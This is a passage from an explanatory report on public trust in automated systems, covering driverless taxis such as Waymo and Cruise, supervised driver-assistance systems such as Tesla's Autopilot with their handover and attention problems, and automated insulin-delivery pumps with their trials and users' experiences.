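Either arrangement can run short of people. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo taxis stopped and blocked junctions. The company explained that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation, and that so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. If 1,000 cars each needed two minutes of attention, 50 people would take 40 minutes to help them all. A support service that works well on ordinary days may therefore fail in an emergency, when many cars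 need help at once.

### What Cruise did not say

The worst collapse of acceptance so far followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

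Pulling over is normally safe after a collision, and it is what a passenger asks for with a stop request. Here it injured the woman further because the car did not detect where she was. An attentive driver would probably have stayed put and looked for her.

Cruise's early public account of the crash described the first impact and the braking but left out the dragging. Employees played video of the crash in meetings with officials without pointing out what happened after the stop. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

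How much of this followed from the crash and how much from the company's failure to disclose the dragging cannot be known. Regulators might have suspended the permits even if the company had told them about it. But the omission took away their reason to believe the company's other claims, and a safety case depends heavily on evidence that only the company holds. Hoppe and colleagues' point that ordinary people judge a vehicle's integrity as well as its abilities applies to its maker too.

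### Waymo's mistakes and recalls

Waymo's low crash rate has not prevented other problems. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety lists incidents in which driverless taxis passed stopped school buses, drove through active police scenes and made illegal U-turns. Few such incidents end in a crash, so they barely affect injury statistics. But they are easy to film, and any parent can see the harm they might have caused.

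A recall of a driverless taxi usually means a software update. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, having already updated them. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 over the school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that some of the encounters with its buses happened after an update that Waymo had intended to fix the problem. An operator can update a fleet overnight, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers, but outsiders can't tell whether the update worked until the same situation comes up again.

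In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to the federal road safety regulator and published an account within days. It said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Nobody can check that comparison without the company's model and data. But unlike Cruise, Waymo itself told regulators about the worst part of the event.

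Waymo's image worsened during 2026, after these events, but a drop in a national average does not show whether any of them caused it. People may have been reacting to job losses, blocked streets or AI in general.

### People who never ordered the taxi

Unlike passengers, pedestrians cannot opt out of driverless taxis. In YouGov's American poll, 27 per cent said they would feel safe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 65 per cent in a city without them. Asked which was safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61 per cent chose a car with an average driver and 11 per cent chose a driverless car. Waymo reports a larger reduction in pedestrian injury crashes than in injury crashes overall, so the fear is out of proportion, at least for its taxis.

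People can also trust driverless cars too much. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about a quarter of people said they would step into the road more readily if the approaching car had no human driver, because they expected its software to make it stop. But software cannot shorten the braking distance. A car that brakes hard at 25 miles per hour on a dry road still travels about 9 metres, so anyone who steps out closer than that relies on it to swerve.

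The interests of riders and pedestrians may also conflict. Deng and He cite a study in which users preferred taxis that would put the passenger's safety first in an unavoidable accident. Such dilemmas are rare, but the same conflict arises in more ordinary choices, such as how long to wait for someone who hesitates at the kerb. A company that listens only to its customers will hear from riders in a hurry and not from the pedestrians they are waiting for.

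Fire crews have made some of the strongest complaints. By the summer of 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way, for example by blocking a fire engine or entering an emergency scene. California's regulator nevertheless allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services that August. A firefighter can shout at a human driver or wave them on, but an empty car may not respond correctly, and someone then has to leave the emergency to deal with it. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to give emergency crews a way to speak to company staff through the car, and to clear their vehicles from an area when officials order it.

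Taxi drivers stand to lose their living. Many people who would never use driverless taxis object on the drivers' behalf, and making the cars drive better will not meet that objection. In YouGov's poll, 59 per cent of Americans named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, as many as named technical malfunctions. Jervis reports that Britons fear job losses most. But in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), by London's city government (the GLA), 1,053 residents could pick up to three concerns, and only 25 per cent chose jobs, compared with 48 per cent who chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations.

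In the same poll, 29 per cent of residents supported driverless taxis in London "in principle" and 42 per cent did not. In America, about three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. American cities often have little say, because states grant the permits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives local authorities more influence, because a company needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing body to get a permit for a taxi-like service. That body can ask for things a pedestrian cannot negotiate alone, such as prompt reports of near misses and a staffed telephone line.

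## Cars that drive while a person must watch

The driver of a car that steers itself must usually be ready to take over at any moment, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, who cannot take the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also makes turns and drives on city streets. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. All four are supervised driving automation (SAE Level 2). American drivers have come to like supervised automation more as they have grown warier of driverless cars. The main danger is therefore that drivers will trust these systems too much and misuse them as a result.

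### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a problem in factories and cockpits that later appeared in cars. Designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The person is left with the hardest part of the job and loses the practice needed to do it.

Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may have only a beginner's skill when taking over. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. They also need time to grasp the situation, but a driver may have only two seconds. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

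Watching is no easier, because vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

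If drivers pay less attention as a car becomes more reliable, much of the safety gain can be lost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car needs its driver to intervene once every 100 miles, and the driver, who is used to this, fails one time in 100. That makes one crash per 10,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the car until it needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has stopped paying attention and now fails half the time. The crash rate only halves, to one per 20,000 miles, although the car needs intervention 100 times less often.

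Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training that person. She suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Car owners can likewise switch the system off now and then, and most still drive manually on some roads, so lost skill is probably a smaller problem for them than lost attention.

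### A handover, step by step

Suppose a car travelling at 70 miles per hour (about 31 metres per second) meets roadworks it cannot handle. Control has to pass to the driver in five steps.

The first is the alert, which a Level 2 system may not give because it can fail to detect a hazard. The driver then has to notice the hazard without help.

Drivers may look away from the road when the system switches itself off. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) recorded 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. The system switched itself off 265 times in 5,514 miles. The median share of drivers' glances that went to the road fell from 91 per cent before it switched off to 69 per cent afterwards. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, perhaps to find out what had happened, and their glances took an average of 6.1 seconds to start returning to normal. A clearer display might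 help them find out faster.

The driver must then work out what is ahead and what the car is still doing, since it may have stopped steering but kept its speed. Next, the driver must decide what to do, such as brake or change lanes, and then do it.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no single figure that fits all situations. The table combines some of their figures with those from the Cadillacs.

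| Situation | Takeover time | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, average | 1.14 s | 36 m |
| Super Cruise, at least one hand on the wheel | 1.8 s | 56 m |
| Super Cruise, hands off | 2.4 s | 75 m |
| 520 cases in published studies, average | 2.72 s | 85 m |
| Older drivers who had been reading, no urgency | 4.33 s | 135 m |
| Slowest average among the 520 cases | 19.79 s | 619 m |

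With firm braking on a dry road, the car travels about another 70 metres before it stops. The manufacturers' records come from people testing the cars, which may be why their times were so short. Some drivers also respond much more slowly than the average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 70 miles per hour, the slowest would have travelled 800 metres in that time.

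Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first action, but the danger may still be growing at that point. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle in front as the automation switched off. For these, they calculated the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the shortest time after the switch was lower than the shortest before it. When drivers braked, the low point came on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Some of this drop is unavoidable because brakes take time to work, but it is still a good reason for a car to keep its collision-avoidance functions ready after it has handed over the steering.

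In the same data, drivers had begun to act before the automation switched off in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, which means many of them were watching. The records cannot show how often a driver should have stepped in but did not.

### What a month of use teaches

Drivers' attention tends to slip as they get used to the system. The insurers' research body IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. After a month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

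IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that, in a study of 29 Volvo drivers, all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups this increased during the month. The third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the beginning, which left less room for an increase.

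The researchers also gave 14 drivers new to automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot checked attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. In just over 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per mile rose by 26 per cent, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to silence them. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings than before.

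The field trials used small groups of volunteers in cars fitted with many cameras, and the volunteers may have behaved better than they would have in private. They may also have saved their distractions for quiet stretches of road, which would make the lapses less dangerous than they sound. The simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring it, which is consistent with the field trials.

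Partial automation may prevent some crashes by steering steadily and cause others by making drivers less attentive, so its overall effect on crashes is hard to tell. Insurance data suggest that the two effects roughly cancel out or that both are small. GM Authority's *Some Active Safety Features Aren't Preventing Collisions, According to IIHS* (2024) reports that adding partial automation to cars with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control brought no measurable further benefit.

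### What names lead people to expect

Some drivers overestimate what these systems can do. In a survey by AAA (2018), 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. In a later AAA survey, described in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, 22 per cent expected such systems to drive the car without any supervision. Public understanding may have improved, but the later survey's mention of supervision may also explain some of the drop. Nearly one in ten drivers in that survey believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept.

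IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that, of five system names IIHS tested on more than 2,000 drivers, Autopilot misled people the most. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) covers a survey of about 600 regular users. Even among these users, 53 per cent of those with Super Cruise, 42 per cent of those with Autopilot and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Super Cruise is a less suggestive name than Autopilot, so names cannot be the whole explanation. Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song.

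The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) tested the effect of presentation on 90 people preparing to drive the same car. Half were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received an upbeat briefing about what it could do. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received a briefing that put more emphasis on its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car would avoid vehicles to its sides, although both briefings stated that it could not. They were also more willing to use a phone while driving. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing because both changed together, but buyers usually encounter them together too.

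Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving in 2024. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot was misleading and broke state law.

### Ways to keep the driver involved

The simplest check is a torque sensor, which detects slight turning force on the steering wheel. A driver can satisfy it by nudging the wheel every few seconds while reading a message, so it has the same weakness as Bainbridge's log, which people can also keep without paying attention. The sensor also annoys drivers who are doing as they should. About half of the Tesla warnings in the month-long trial came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

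A camera pointed at the driver's face is a more relevant check of attention. Super Cruise has used one from early on, and Autopilot since 2021. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests of 14 systems in which engineers covered the camera, looked down and held a foam block the size of a phone. No system caught everything. Ford's came close, with an immediate alert when something hid the camera or the driver's face, but it did not detect that the driver's hands were full. A camera also cannot tell whether someone staring at the road is thinking about it, and even with one, more than half of Super Cruise users felt that their car drove itself.

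The tests also covered what the car does after it detects a lapse in attention. IIHS wants two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, a third kind or an emergency slowdown within 20, and a slowdown no later than 35 seconds. The car should then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

| | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Poor | Marginal | Poor |
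| Timely reminders | Met every requirement | Met every requirement | Nearly met them |
| Slowdown, call for help and lock-out | Missed at least one | Had all three | Missed at least one |
| Changes lanes without the driver's input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps helping when the driver steers within the lane | Yes | No | No |

IIHS tested the Tesla with software from before the December 2023 recall. The ratings show how a car responds to a distracted engineer and do not measure whether higher-rated systems have fewer crashes.

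Escalating warnings change behaviour. Drivers in the Tesla trial usually responded to the first reminder within about three seconds, and they let fewer reminders escalate over the weeks. However, they learned to respond to the reminder rather than to pay attention. Such warnings would probably work better if drivers could satisfy the sensor only by paying attention.

Locking drivers out of the system when they ignore every warning does not necessarily change their behavior. One driver caused 12 of the 16 lock-outs in the trial. Each lasted only until the end of the trip, so a longer ban might have had more effect. A lock-out also has to begin with the car slowing down, because switching off the automated steering would hand control to a driver who has shown no sign of being ready for it.

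Another approach is to keep the driver involved through shared steering control, which lets the driver move the car within its lane while the system keeps helping. BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist work this way, whereas Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with these systems, who watched videos of driving situations. Owners with BlueCruise or ProPILOT Assist were 40 per cent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a trailer that was touching the lane line, and 48 per cent less likely when the trailer had been weaving.

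Perhaps people hesitate to steer when they have to switch the system back on each time. But the owners had chosen different brands and were predicting their own behaviour, so the design may explain only part of the difference. Most owners of all four systems believed that theirs shared the steering with them. For Tesla and GM drivers this was a dangerous mistake, because a small steering correction could leave them with less help than they thought.

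Drivers object to monitoring less than manufacturers might fear. In the 2022 survey, some found attention reminders annoying, but the vast majority considered them helpful and said they felt safer with them. A slim majority of those who had experienced a lock-out found it irritating, but after hearing what lock-outs were for, most respondents agreed that they would feel safer with them. The survey did not include people who had stopped using the system because they disliked being watched. A cabin camera also raises the question of who can see the footage, and drivers have little way to check what the manufacturer tells them.

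### The Autopilot investigation

In August 2021 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The inquiry grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the findings.

That total includes 165 crashes that were another vehicle's fault, 131 that the investigators could not classify and 81 that were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully switched on, so it is not a count of Autopilot's failures. The most serious group was 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

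For 109 of these crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in published studies. Yet drivers braked less than a second before impact, or not at all, in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on braking. Drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks.

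A second group of crashes began when the driver steered. In 55 cases that investigators examined in detail, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of these crashes happened within five seconds of the switch-off. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off, whereas the rival systems it tested paused and resumed by themselves. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use almost anywhere.

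A sample of crashes leaves out every time a driver stepped in successfully, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla could not supply a reliable rate either, because it mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes that police record. NHTSA instead relied on the pattern of avoidable crashes, which showed a design problem but not that Autopilot was more dangerous than driving unaided.

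On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla conceded in its filing that in certain circumstances the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more checks and alerts. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, Recall Query opened* describes one addition, an eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

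By April 2024 NHTSA had found 20 crashes in updated cars and opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that choice. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the regulator tested cars with the camera covered, warnings began no differently after the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 updated cars, almost 99 per cent of the total. This high completion rate does not show whether drivers now watch the road.

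In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, because some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted news agency report, lists 58 incidents at that stage, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. These failures leave the driver less time to take over, because a driver who expects the car to stop at a red light may not realise that it won't until it enters the junction.

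### Who answers for a supervised car

At Level 2, the person behind the wheel is legally the driver. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using a driving assistance system. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) describes the charge against him. The charge does not prove his guilt, nor does his statement establish what the software was doing.

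A civil court may still hold the manufacturer partly liable. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 Florida crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction, killed a woman and badly injured her companion. The driver had looked down for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, because he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to him and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which implies that a designer who gives someone an almost impossible task bears some responsibility when they fail.

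### When the driver may look away

Level 3 cars relieve the driver of constantly monitoring the road, which people cannot do reliably. The driver may watch a film until the car requests a handover, so the car must detect its limits early enough for the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in December 2021, at first worked only in slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

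The handover becomes harder, because the driver may have no idea what is happening outside. Liang and colleagues conclude that handovers go better when the car allows more time than the driver needs, but worse when the warning comes much too early, partly because people may take it for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will take and add a margin, so someone who is reading would get more time than someone looking ahead. The prediction would have to be accurate, since an error could leave the slowest drivers with the least margin.

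UN Regulation No. 157, which covers such cars, requires the car to stop itself if nobody responds to a request to take over. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. At 70 miles per hour, the car covers 313 metres in that time. Ten seconds is more than enough for the average driver in the takeover studies, but too little for some of the slowest.

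Liability varies by country. German law lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must take over promptly when the system signals them to or when the car obviously can no longer handle the situation. The vehicle's registered keeper remains liable to victims, whose claims the keeper's insurer normally pays, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further in protecting the person in the driving seat, who will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself once the Act's rules are fully in force. The company behind the system will then be accountable to the regulator. Insurers will compensate victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

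The British immunity ends when the driver takes control or when the time allowed for the handover runs out. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds may therefore become responsible while still working out what is happening, and would have kept the protection longer by using the whole period to look around first.

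## Automated insulin delivery: trusting a pump with a dangerous drug

Someone who takes over from an insulin pump may wait an hour to see much effect, whereas a driver who takes over the steering feels the car respond at once. Nobody can take back a dose already under the skin, and an overdose can kill. Even so, some people with diabetes wanted automatic dosing enough to build their own systems before any regulator had approved one.

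In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that moves sugar (glucose) out of the blood. About 9.5 million people had the disease in 2025, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review. They have to supply the insulin themselves. If they take too little, glucose rises, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, much sooner. Too much insulin makes glucose fall, and a severe low can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death. The usual goal is to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The dose needed changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep, so a person without automation makes dosing decisions all day.

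### From a glucose reading to a dose

A closed loop measures a quantity, acts on it and measures again, without a person in between. In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin reports glucose about every five minutes, a program on the pump or a phone calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube.

The program has to forecast because insulin works slowly. Suppose glucose is 8 mmol/L. A recent snack will raise it by 2.2 over the next half hour, and insulin from earlier doses will lower it by 2. The forecast is 8.2, so little needs to change. A program that ignored the earlier insulin would forecast 10.2 and give a dose the person did not need.

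Many systems use a method called model predictive control. The program uses equations for how food and insulin affect glucose to forecast the results of different sequences of doses. It picks the sequence that keeps predicted glucose closest to the target, but delivers only the first dose. It repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives, so it can correct a poor forecast before the error grows.

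Most systems on sale are hybrid closed loops, which adjust the background insulin by themselves. The user must still estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and take a dose before eating, because even fast-acting insulin works more slowly than food raises glucose. A hybrid system is therefore autonomous between meals but leaves some of the largest doses of the day to the user. A fully closed loop also handles meals without the user announcing them, but it responds late because it can act only once glucose has begun to rise.

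### Limits on the controller

Controllers have built-in limits in case a forecast is wrong. Control-IQ, a hybrid system from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it responds as follows.

| Forecast glucose (mmol/L) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Stops background insulin |
| 3.9 to 6.2 | Reduces it |
| 6.2 to 8.9 | Delivers the rate in the user's settings |
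| 8.9 to 10 | Increases it |
| Above 10 | Increases it and, at most once an hour, adds 60 per cent of the calculated correction |

The partial correction leaves a margin for error, because low blood sugar can become dangerous much faster than high blood sugar. It also makes the pump's response look too weak to someone watching a high number on the screen. If sensor readings stop, the pump soon returns to the rate in the user's settings, because it is unsafe to base a new dose on an old reading.

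Researchers are also testing controllers that learn how to dose. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter Based* (2026) describes one with a safety limiter, which its developers tested on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children. A separate limiter is attractive for the same reason as Dixon's modular robots, because engineers can check the largest permitted dose without understanding everything the learned part does. The limiter protects less against a faulty sensor if it relies on the same readings as the controller.

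### Patients made of equations

A developer can try a new controller on simulated patients before putting real patients at risk. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop controllers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes the simulator, which models the errors that particular glucose sensors make and how particular pumps deliver insulin. Its 300 virtual patients are divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each is a set of numbers describing, for example, how strongly that patient responds to insulin.

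According to *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, the simulator runs a day of closed-loop control in under two seconds, so a day for all 300 virtual patients would take less than ten minutes, even one at a time. Developers can also simulate situations that would be unethical to arrange for a real person. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, failed communication and unannounced meals.

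*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system in type 1* reports that the first version underestimated low glucose. A controller could therefore look safer in simulation than it was. The 2013 version changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels and added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose again. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, notes that in both versions the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner, although real people's response to insulin varies through the day. A 2017 version corrected this.

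A controller that fails on simulated patients is probably not worth trying on real ones, but *Diabetes Technology* warns that success in simulation does not guarantee good results in people. The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute only for animal trials, so developers still needed human trials.

### From a supervised hotel to the bedroom

Human trials usually begin with doctors close by. In *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Automated Insulin*, Ekhlaspour, Schoelwer and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Control-IQ on 12 children aged two to five. Small children are hard to treat because they need tiny doses, eat and play unpredictably, and often cannot say they feel unwell. The families spent 48 hours in a hotel with a doctor always present, then three days at home. A trained adult had to stay with the child throughout, and staff followed the readings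 remotely.

At home the loop was active 97.5 per cent of the time. Before the trial the children had spent 61.7 per cent of the time between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. This rose to 76.5 per cent in the hotel but only 68 per cent at home, and the home improvement could be due to chance. No child had a severe low or ketoacidosis, but the trial covered only 60 child-days. That record would be compatible with one severe low per child every 20 days, by the same arithmetic used earlier for miles without a death.

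*Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) combined two earlier trials in which nobody monitored participants remotely. Twenty-four adults and 16 adolescents each spent three or four weeks with an overnight closed loop and the same time with an ordinary pump and sensor. They used the loop on 87 per cent of nights, or 856 in all. It delivered 17 per cent more insulin overnight, yet the typical participant spent less time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (1.9 per cent, compared with 2.9), which is possible when a controller times insulin well.

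Two adults had severe lows during the weeks with the loop. In both cases the pump had lost its wireless connection to the controller an hour earlier. The controller had already stopped the insulin because it forecast a low, but it could not counteract the insulin already in the body. One person had been unusually active that day, and the other had probably received too much insulin while changing the pump's tubing. Both had a history of not feeling their lows, and both recovered. The loop did not cause these emergencies, but a person who sleeps soundly because a loop is running is poorly prepared to respond when it disconnects.

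Participants also had to compare the sensor with a finger-prick test each evening. If the sensor read more than 3 mmol/L too high, they recalibrated it before starting the loop, because a reading that is too high leads to an overdose. The researchers had assessed this rule by computer modelling before participants followed it at home.

Larger and longer trials found similar gains.

| Trial | Time in range with the loop | Time in range without it |
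|---|---|---|
| Overnight loop, 40 people, 3 to 4 weeks | 59% | 41% |
| Control-IQ, 12 young children, 5 days | 71% | 62% |
| Control-IQ, 168 people aged 14 and over, 6 months | 71% | 59% |
| Open-source system (the CREATE trial), 97 people aged 7 to 70, 24 weeks | 71% | 55% |
| Fully closed loop, 26 adults, 8 weeks | 50% | 36% |

The overnight trial used a narrower target range of 3.9 to 8 mmol/L, so its percentages look low beside the others. The fully closed-loop trial admitted only adults whose glucose had been high for months, which made good control harder to achieve. People in the comparison periods also had pumps and sensors, so most of the gain came from the automation. An extra ten percentage points in the target range is 2.4 hours a day. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether the loop prevents damage to eyes or kidneys.

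### Watching the graphs

Despite the trial results, users still had to test the pump for themselves. One parent told researchers that it would be "delivering deadly insulin into my son, 24/7", and planned not to let him out of sight. Three interview studies describe what happened next. Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues interviewed users of a hybrid loop and parents for *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use of a Day-and-Night Hybrid* (2019). Burnside, Haitana and colleagues interviewed Māori participants in New Zealand's CREATE trial for *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes using open-source automated insulin* (2023). Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues interviewed adults from the trial of the fully closed loop for *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults with Type 1* (2024).

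| | Hybrid loop | Open-source system | Fully closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 10 adults, 5 adolescents, 9 parents | 5 adults, 5 children, 5 family members | 11 adults |
| Time using it | 3 months | 24 weeks (one child left after 12) | 8 weeks |
| Usual period of close watching | Several weeks | Days | A few days to two weeks |

The users' accounts are very similar. One user of the hybrid loop spent the first week "looking at the graphs sort of every five minutes", then checked them less and less. People relaxed once they had seen the system make decisions that looked logical and respond to high and low glucose faster than they could. One man carried his old pump as a backup for his first couple of weeks with the full loop but never needed it. He also tested the loop by eating half a cake and a packet of biscuits and drinking a carton of orange juice.

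That kind of trust is better founded than most passengers' trust in a driverless taxi. After years of practice, the users could compare each dose with what they would have done themselves, and they could see the result within hours. But a few good weeks are weak evidence that rare faults won't occur. The five teenagers in *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes using closed-loop* also found that seeing all the data built trust but could become overwhelming.

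Some parents, and people without fixed routines, needed more than good performance to trust the hybrid loop. They trusted it only after learning that it estimated insulin needs from the previous few days. That explained why it did badly at the start of a school holiday, and they stopped mistaking its poor results on such days for malfunctions. Lee and See would call this trust based on process. Briefly explaining the estimation method in the initial training could have saved these families weeks of worry.

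People distrusted advice they could not understand. Some participants in the CREATE trial ate sugar to treat low blood glucose, entered it into the system and later found that the system had counted it when recommending a dose of insulin. Taking insulin for that sugar looks like a mistake to someone who has just recovered from a low. The system was counting all the carbohydrate in the body, but nobody had explained this to the participants.

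The interviews probably give too favourable a picture of the technology. All three groups had volunteered for trials and already used pumps, and Lawton and colleagues describe their sample as educated and highly motivated. A member of the trial team conducted the Māori interviews, and one of the paper's authors, Dana Lewis, helped create the open-source system. In the full-loop trial, the questionnaire results were also less positive than the interviews. Everyone who answered was happy to have the system control their glucose, but scores for diabetes-related distress and for confidence about low blood glucose did not differ significantly from those with ordinary treatment.

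### An override that makes things worse

During the watching period, many people intervened. One hybrid-loop user gave extra insulin whenever the system seemed too slow. A parent who kept stepping in to prevent lows found that glucose control improved without these interventions. Several Māori participants also overrode their system when in doubt and later judged this counterproductive.

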